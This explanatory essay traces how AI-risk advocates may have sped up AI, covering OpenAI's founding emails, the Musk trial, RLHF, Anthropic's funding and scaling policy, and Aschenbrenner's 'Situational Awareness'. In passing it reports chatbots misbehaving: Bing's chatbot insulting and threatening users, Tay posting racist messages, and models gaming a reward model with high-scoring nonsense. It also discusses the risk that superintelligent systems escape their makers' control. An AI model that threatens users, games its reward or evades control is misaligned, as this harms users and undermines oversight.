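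Yudkowsky has since said that OpenAI came out of a conference about "the looming risk of AI disaster", according to remarks reproduced on Quotewise, a quotation site. He doesn't name the conference in that passage, but he dates his dismay to 2015, so he very probably means the one in Puerto Rico. The link between the conference and OpenAI is still an inference, because the participants are on record but no published email shows anyone planning a laboratory there.

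Altman was then running Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. In February 2015, three months before he proposed a laboratory, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He accepted the central claim of Bostrom's book, the advocates' main text, and recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, the advocates' oldest organisation.

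On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought it almost definitely was not, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

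A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory. Its mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he said seemed the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". They had also been discussing a letter in favour of regulation, and Altman suggested releasing it only once the laboratory was under way. Musk replied on 24 June, "Agree on all".

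Altman accepted the warning and took it as a reason to build. If he had thought a halt was possible, the same fear might have led him to campaign for one. The emails don't show how strongly he believed any of this, because he was writing to a rich man who was well known to fear AI and whose money he wanted.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a simpler explanation in court, where Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk said he had worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously.

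The dates don't fit this well. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had already agreed to Altman's plan. Fortune (2023) reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013. That is early enough to help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but two years too early to have led directly to OpenAI. The men may have argued more than once, but Altman made the proposal and didn't mention Page's opinions in it.

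People also disagree about what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, which goes through the court exhibits, quotes Musk's sworn statement that Page broke with him because OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google. If so, they fell out over hiring as much as over what AI would mean for humanity.

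Hassabis had his own grievance, about the first meeting of DeepMind's new ethics board, held at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. Mallaby writes that Musk, who was a board member, and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then used them to double-cross Hassabis. The emails support part of this complaint, because Musk had agreed to help start a competitor seven weeks earlier. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best researchers together in one team, but after OpenAI launched in December there were at least two teams.

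### AI itself, or whoever controls it

The founders of OpenAI feared both AI itself and the people who might control it. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. But when the founders discussed money, hiring or urgency, they mostly wrote about DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk urged higher pay because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, in answer to a reporter's question, he wrote that AI called for caution and that no single company or person should control it, and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

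Two years later the tone was more desperate. PC Gamer quotes a February 2018 message in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down. That December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change, and that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

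By then the founders had also begun to fear one another. In 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for its computing, and Musk wanted initial control of it. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and he left OpenAI's board the following February.

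In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner for this reason. This is unusually frank evidence of mixed motives, because they were writing privately to people who could have used the admission against them. An undated note among the exhibits is blunter. Its writer mentions "race dynamics" with Hassabis and the need to get there first, and says that being "Kings of AI" would not be so bad. PC Gamer takes the writer to be Altman, but the authorship is uncertain, and parts of the note read like notes on a conversation.

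In what they wrote to each other, the founders expressed more fear of a rival controlling AI than of AI itself. The charge against the advocates would be weaker if the founders had only wanted to beat Google in business, but they feared a dictatorship. That fear made sense only if AGI would give its owner overwhelming power, and Bostrom had argued at length in *Superintelligence* that the first such system might do so. What the advocates said about AI's power therefore helped make Google frightening, even to people who gave less thought to their warnings that AI could escape control.

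One exception is a January 2018 message in which Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He was arguing for more spending on safety and for a large expansion of OpenAI.

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name the published version omits sent Musk a link to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, and warned him that giving AI away might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and AI can suddenly improve very fast, then publishing everything helps unscrupulous people. He replied that OpenAI would share less of its science as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.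 Fortune (2024) reports that Musk answered "Yup".

### What the trial settled

The founders wrote these emails years before Musk's lawsuit, but the parties to the lawsuit chose which ones the public saw first. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in a post arguing that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company and absolute control. Musk's lawyers, by contrast, needed to show that he had funded a charity.

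Both sides also had reason to describe OpenAI's origins as idealistic. Musk told the jury that he could have made OpenAI a business but chose not to, "for the public good". Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first priority. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that he acknowledged holding a stake that might be worth more than $20 billion. Musk had launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

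Witnesses disagreed about how much control Musk had wanted. Altman testified that Musk had wanted "total control" of a for-profit company and had speculated about passing it on to his children, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Musk said that his majority would have shrunk as other investors joined, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). His emails of September 2017 partly support both accounts, since he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly.

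The verdict does not help settle any of this. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors took less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. Bloomberg Law noted that the case left his core claims untested. Gonzalez Rogers had also told the lawyers that she was not holding a trial on the safety risks of AI, so neither side had to prove why anybody had founded the company.

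### Altman's tweet and Yudkowsky's verdict

On 3 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody respectable took AGI seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the tweet.

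The claim about DeepMind is the best supported, since Metz and colleagues report the introduction to Thiel. The claim about people's interest is plausible but vague. Altman was in contact with Yudkowsky's institute by early 2015, though the writer he praised then was Bostrom, who had drawn on Yudkowsky's work. The claim about OpenAI rests only on Altman's word. He was in a position to know, but none of the 2015 emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives* mentions Yudkowsky.

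Altman was also teasing an opponent. Yudkowsky had been accusing AI companies of endangering everyone, so the suggestion that he had started them would probably have stung. Altman later added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman believes the safest course is probably to reach AGI early and progress slowly from there, so he had no reason to play down the acceleration. His tweet sounds like an insider's honest recollection, but it would be a mistake to read it as a confession or as a measurement of Yudkowsky's influence.

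Yudkowsky agrees that the launch of OpenAI was important, but he thinks it was a disaster. In 2021 he wrote that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done mattered in comparison. He thought that researchers had been starting to cooperate and that the launch ended this. In the remarks on Quotewise he also says that the founders misunderstood the problem. In his view, they tried to open everything up and accelerate because they worried that a secret elite would get AI, when the real trouble was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

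Mallaby's account of Hassabis's hopes for a single team partly supports the idea that OpenAI damaged cooperation. But it is unclear how much cooperation existed before OpenAI. Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were competing for researchers before 2015, and few of their executives would have joined a project within Google.

### Would DeepMind have existed anyway?

In 2010 Hassabis had few potential funders. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby, Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's fund, championed DeepMind when most people saw AI as a dead end. A refusal might have ended the company. But Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and would probably have tried another way of reaching him. DeepMind also later raised money from investors with no connection to the advocates, such as the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's fund.

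The shortage did not last. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students, one of them Sutskever, showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The three then auctioned themselves, and Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. After that, a founder with Hassabis's talents could surely have raised £1.4 million. So Yudkowsky's introduction may have given DeepMind a head start of about two years, though no document can confirm the figure.

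It is harder to say how those two years affected AI as a whole. Google had started its own deep learning project, Google Brain, in 2011, and Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. DeepMind's most famous early achievement was AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. AlphaGo drew enormous attention to AI, but language models are not based on it. Without DeepMind, the field would have lost a brilliant laboratory and some publicity, but it would probably have reached language models at about the same time.

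DeepMind may have mattered more because of the reaction it provoked. Musk helped found OpenAI largely to stop Hassabis and Google. If DeepMind had started later, or had never become part of Google, he would have had less to fear in 2015, though he might still have feared Page and Google Brain.

### Would OpenAI?

By 2015 no one needed to warn the technology companies that AI mattered. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Google was then by far the dominant company in machine learning and that Microsoft was watching for a way to take part. In early 2016 Brockman told Musk that one researcher was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares, and that another had an informal offer there of about $1.25 million. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000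 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000.

In the same email, Sutskever argued that hardware limits what AI researchers can discover. He expected them to find the right algorithms once they had enough of it, just as physicists make discoveries once they have a big enough particle accelerator. If he was right, OpenAI cannot have done much to bring AGI forward in its early years, because it owned so few of the chips. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would presumably have stayed at Google, where he had been working.

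But OpenAI could offer recruits a moral mission that its rivals lacked. Its founding researchers accepted offers of $175,000 a year, which the company raised by $100,000 the day after the launch to fend off competitors. On launch day, Altman told Musk that recruits were welcoming DeepMind's counter-offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman later called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. A new laboratory with an ordinary commercial purpose would have had to match Google's pay, and Musk, who gave about $38 million in all, might not have supported it. Much of the mission's appeal came from the danger of AI, and of Google owning it. This is probably the best evidence in the emails that OpenAI would not have existed in 2015 without the warnings.

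OpenAI's greatest effect on the race came later. According to the book review, DeepMind underestimated the value of making models larger and fell behind for a while around 2019, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, seemed short-sighted about AI. Bill Gates doubted that large language models would work until OpenAI showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of 60 biology questions correctly in August 2022. At the time, companies were fairly cautious about releasing such models, but Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Google rushed out its own chatbot in response, and a few months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

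So OpenAI probably did bring commercial chatbots forward, perhaps by a year or more, and it certainly increased competitive pressure. It is less clear how much of this resulted from the warnings. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of AI, but by 2022 it was behaving much like any other company. In an email that October, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman told the board that he wanted to release a small language model before a competitor did. He explained that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

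Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, and points out that most of the book's evidence is about Musk and Altman starting a competition for reasons unrelated to China. The emails mostly support the reviewer. China comes up in July 2017, when OpenAI was already a year and a half old. Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "Maybe another reason to change course".

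### Better than the alternatives?

Some people who accept that the advocates helped create these companies think the result was good. They argue that if somebody was going to build AGI, it is better for the leading laboratories to have founders who took the danger seriously than for banks or the ordinary research divisions of technology companies to lead. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar case for Altman in November 2023, days after the company's board dismissed and then reinstated him. Achiam (2023) called Altman's record on safety far from perfect but better by "a huge margin" than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI and said that in 2019 he had strongly opposed selling AI at all.

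The people who might have led AI development instead did think differently about its risks. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company tried to buy DeepMind, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. DeepMind's founders turned down his higher offer partly to keep their conditions on military use and oversight. Founders who didn't fear AI would have had little reason to demand those conditions.

This argument works better for DeepMind than for OpenAI. Google would have had an AI laboratory in any case, and buying DeepMind put people who worried about the risks in senior positions there. OpenAI gave Google a competitor instead of replacing it as a developer of AGI, and any care its founders brought has to be weighed against the care that both companies gave up as they tried to beat each other. But DeepMind's conditions have not lasted well. Axios reports that in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use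 its Gemini models, which DeepMind builds, for "any lawful government purpose".

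## Anthropic, and the money, staff and methods that safety advocates gave AI companies

Some people who feared AI took jobs at OpenAI, helped fund it, developed techniques that it used in its products, and in 2021 founded Anthropic to compete with it. These contributions could have brought AI closer even if nobody outside the companies had ever heard a warning. They are also easier to trace than the influence of a book, because grant records and papers show who did what and when.

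### A grant and a seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, expected its partnership with OpenAI to achieve more than the money itself. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

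OpenAI spent about $30 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was a large contribution, especially once Musk had left. It may have helped keep the laboratory going until Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. But the contribution can't have paid for much of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first made OpenAI's rivals take notice, because OpenAI trained the model on a supercomputer Microsoft built for the company.

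The board seat did not give safety advocates lasting control. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and Toner had agreed to step down.

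### Teaching a language model what people like

The advocates' best-known technical contribution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet, or it may imitate the abuse it has read there. RLHF corrects this in three steps:

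1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Contractors do this many thousands of times.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores one point more should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more about 88%.
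3. The language model writes a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model discourages it from finding nonsense that happens to score well.

The reward model stands in for the contractors, so the language model can practise on far more answers than people could ever read.

Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version for deep learning in June 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a graceful backflip, and a formula for human values would be much harder to write. Christiano saw the technique as a first step towards supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

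Training on human feedback also made language models much more useful. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations and feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way as the smaller model.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thinks AI would still be a minor story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users coaxed into posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Alignment work makes a model more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and in his view the divide between safety research and capabilities research is mostly false. In *ASI existential risk* (2025),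 he calls this work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies will pay for anyway because it helps them sell. He thinks the market undersupplies safety work that nobody can sell, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading.

### Days, weeks or months

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work, arguing that researchers had to try the basic solution to alignment and see where it failed before they could study the harder problems. He also argues that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that companies had other ways to control a model's behavior. He thinks that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then to rush. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not one of the top ten,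 and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this beneath the post. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he put ChatGPT's effect on AI at the equivalent of about $10 billion in extra investment. No other capabilities laboratory had built the necessary system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. (DeepMind had in fact published a chatbot trained with RLHF, called Sparrow, in September 2022, but one of its leaders, Geoffrey Irving, had also come from OpenAI's safety team.)

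Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment. Habryka also worried about competitive pressure, since Google and Microsoft were now racing each other and he expected that to make regulation harder.

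The technical evidence is mixed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, to score well on a reward model. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, but the two models may also have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. His example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and other readers blamed poor data for its behavior.

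A later experiment partly supports Christiano. In May 2023 researchers at Meta described LIMA, a model they had trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. But it responded unsafely to about a fifth of the 30 sensitive requests the researchers gave it. Without RLHF, OpenAI could probably have built a chatbot that people liked, but it would have had more trouble building one it was willing to release to the public.

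### Anthropic's founding and its first investors

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes the company as a rival focused on safety and business customers. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that members of the group felt Altman had let them believe they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already made up his mind. She thinks they left over safety, but also because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

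Some of Anthropic's founders had discovered scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall predictably as its makers add data, computing power and parameters. These laws implied that competing would keep getting more expensive, and one person who left with Amodei told Hao that "we're on a clock". The founders' confidence in rapid progress therefore gave them a reason to start a competitor at once.

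Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who feared AI. Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of stealing his customers' money. FTX supplied about 70% of the money from the two rounds, but its shares in Anthropic carried no votes.

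Tallinn says Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but took his because they did not want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He is probably right about the first round, since Inflection, a start-up that DeepMind co-founder Suleyman helped found, raised $225 million in 2022 before it had a product. It is less clear who else would have put $500 million into Anthropic in April 2022. The question soon stopped mattering, because Amazon invested $8 billion in the company in 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion in one round at a valuation of $965 billion.

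The early investors may have given Anthropic a head start of about a year, at a time when few companies were building large language models. Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. His policy is roughly to invest and spend the proceeds on safety. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

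### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies its existence partly by saying that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, and partly by what Amodei calls a "race to the top". On this argument, a safety-minded company at the frontier can set standards that others must match, because customers, recruits and regulators will notice who is less careful. This can work only if some precautions help a company compete, whereas in the Armstrong model precautions only slow a team down.

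Anthropic's main attempt to set a standard was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied safeguards to capabilities. Once a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger security and protections against misuse before releasing it. If safeguards fell behind, the company would pause training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 account of the policy's history, says the company hoped the announcement would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies.

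According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for scaling AI responsibly, 11 others have followed, and regulators have built on the idea. OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments also contributed. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to set out their policies on "responsible capability scaling", and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. But Britain's wording closely resembles Anthropic's, and Anthropic had been promoting the idea to British officials.

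Rivals copied Anthropic's products at least as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, in February 2025. OpenAI had a similar tool by April and Google by June. In October 2024 Anthropic offered developers a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing, and OpenAI released its own version three months later. So a safety-minded company at the frontier can raise the standard for capabilities as well as for safety.

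Anthropic at first held back. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and in March 2023 it wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities. This restraint did not prevent a race, since a rumour about Anthropic's plans was enough to make OpenAI hurry. Anthropic, which safety advocates had helped to fund, also used the race narrative to raise money. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It expected the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 to be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

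Some supporters felt misled. One LessWrong commenter recalled that Moskovitz had believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Several employees told the commenter that this had never been an explicit commitment, only a priority at the time.

The policy has also become looser. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version. In a personal post about the change, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI would rather a company be honest about the limits of its commitments than make promises it won't keep, but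 fears that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

In 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Amodei and his circle had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, but admitted that the analysis was not balanced. The argument relies more on their earlier work at OpenAI, where Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, than on what they did at Anthropic.

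According to Hao, whose book the critic relies on, this work began partly as safety research. Amodei wanted to apply human feedback to something more interesting than a simulated robot, and for that he needed a language model good enough to discuss human values. He came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale them up as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. For GPT-3 he wanted to use 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips at once, when most laboratories considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

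The lead did not last, because OpenAI published its methods and began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Four future founders of Anthropic, including Amodei, co-wrote the scaling laws paper that January, which showed competitors that larger models would keep improving. When Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019, he brought a memo in favour of scaling language models, and DeepMind later put more resources into them because of GPT-3.

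The critic rejects three defences of this work. The first is that somebody else would soon have done it. Google had invented the transformer, but its leaders did not commit to very large language models until ChatGPT frightened them, and a Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. The second is that scaling first gave developers the chance to make the models safe. The critic doubts this, since most of the resulting safety work was superficial and customers would have demanded it anyway. The third is that using more computing power early prevents a sudden jump later, when chips are cheaper and more plentiful. The critic replies that buying chips leads Nvidia to make more of them.

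The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That estimate looks too high for GPT-3 alone. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, Google trained one with 11 billion in the autumn, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion by February 2020. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, one the size of GPT-3 would have appeared in early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 did. But Nvidia, Google and Microsoft may have been following GPT-2, which Amodei's team had also helped to scale up, so their progress doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI.

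Christiano comes fairly close to agreeing with the critic on this point. In the discussion of his own post, he said that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was based on their part in training language models, not on RLHF.

The essay drew strong objections when it appeared on LessWrong. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 called it one-sided, thought many of its factual claims were wrong, and wrote, "I strongly disagree, and would have quit and spoken out years ago otherwise". The employee had seen a great deal of private information but gave few details, and had an obvious interest in the answer. Another reader argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on it, the main result is that the people who do build it care less about the risk, and that any slowdown would be small by comparison. The critic replied that the slowdown would not have been small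 in this case, because nobody else had been ready to scale up so fast.

### From warnings to jobs

Equally skilled researchers who had never worried about AI would have built the same GPT-3 for OpenAI. So whether the warnings are at all to blame for it depends on why the researchers who did worry were at OpenAI, and what they would have done otherwise.

For some of them, the warnings probably made little difference to their choice of field. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014 and 2015 and noticed there that larger models trained on more data kept getting better. Alec Radford, who built the first GPT, was not working on alignment. Christiano, by contrast, had studied theoretical computer science and went to OpenAI in 2017 to work on alignment, and he might never have trained a neural network without the arguments about AI risk.

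Career advice also brought people in. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, recommended jobs at leading AI companies to people who wanted to reduce the risk. In 2018, to show its audience how to get such jobs, it interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who had left a doctorate at Stanford and prepared for about six weeks before OpenAI hired him. A year later he was the lead author of OpenAI's first paper on applying human feedback to large language models. 80,000 Hours now mostly limits its Anthropic listings to jobs connected with safety, but employees can later move to other jobs at the company, and safety work can also improve the product, as RLHF did.

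No one has counted how many employees came to the companies this way, or estimated how much less capable the companies' models would be without them. The effect was probably largest at OpenAI before 2021 and in Anthropic's first two years, when both companies were small and few other people wanted to work on very large language models. After ChatGPT's release, salaries rose and thousands of engineers applied, so the companies could have filled most of these jobs with people who had never read about AI risk.

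## Situational Awareness and similar essays: their traceable effects on policy and investment

Leopold Aschenbrenner came into the AI industry through the safety movement. He co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism group, worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and in 2023 joined the OpenAI team researching how to control superintelligent systems. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information, though he says he had only asked three outside researchers to comment on a planning document. In June, still in his early twenties, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and launched an investment fund of the same name.

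*Situational Awareness* is the piece of writing about AI risk most likely to have pushed the US government towards a race, if any single piece did. Five months after it appeared, an official commission proposed a project very similar to the one it describes.

### From a trend line to a government project

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner attributes much of the difference to greater computing power and to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. He estimates that each improves about threefold a year, so together they multiply "effective compute" by ten each year. He expects a further 100,000-fold increase in the four years to the end of 2027. (Tenfold growth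 a year would give only a 10,000-fold increase, so the larger figure requires the trends to speed up.) He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools.

After that, he expects AI to improve itself. A company could run hundreds of millions of automated researchers, and he thinks they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Superintelligence would then follow AGI almost at once.

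His military argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, relies on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence produces a century of military progress in less than a decade, he reasons, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even let a country find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines, a claim that Fearon disputes in the RAND collection. Aschenbrenner thinks China could still compete, because it builds power stations much faster than America does and could steal the algorithms from American laboratories, whose security he considers dreadful.

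Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and Aschenbrenner accepts that failure could be catastrophic. This is partly why he wants America to have a long lead over China. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to make its AI safer, which it could not do with a lead of two months. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that believed in superintelligence enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once America had clearly won.

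The last step, which he describes in *The Project*, is some form of government takeover. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will have merged more or less voluntarily, Congress will be appropriating trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site. He does not think this requires outright nationalisation, since the companies might work for the Pentagon on contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

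### How the danger became a reason to hurry

Aschenbrenner takes most of his premises from the risk advocates, agreeing that superintelligence is near, that it will be immensely powerful and that its makers may lose control of it. In *Parting Thoughts* he praises the "doomers" for their foresight but calls their proposals naive, mainly because they ignore the threat from authoritarian states. His own position, "AGI realism", holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "We need to not screw it up". A reader who accepts these claims will conclude that the danger makes it more urgent to get ahead.

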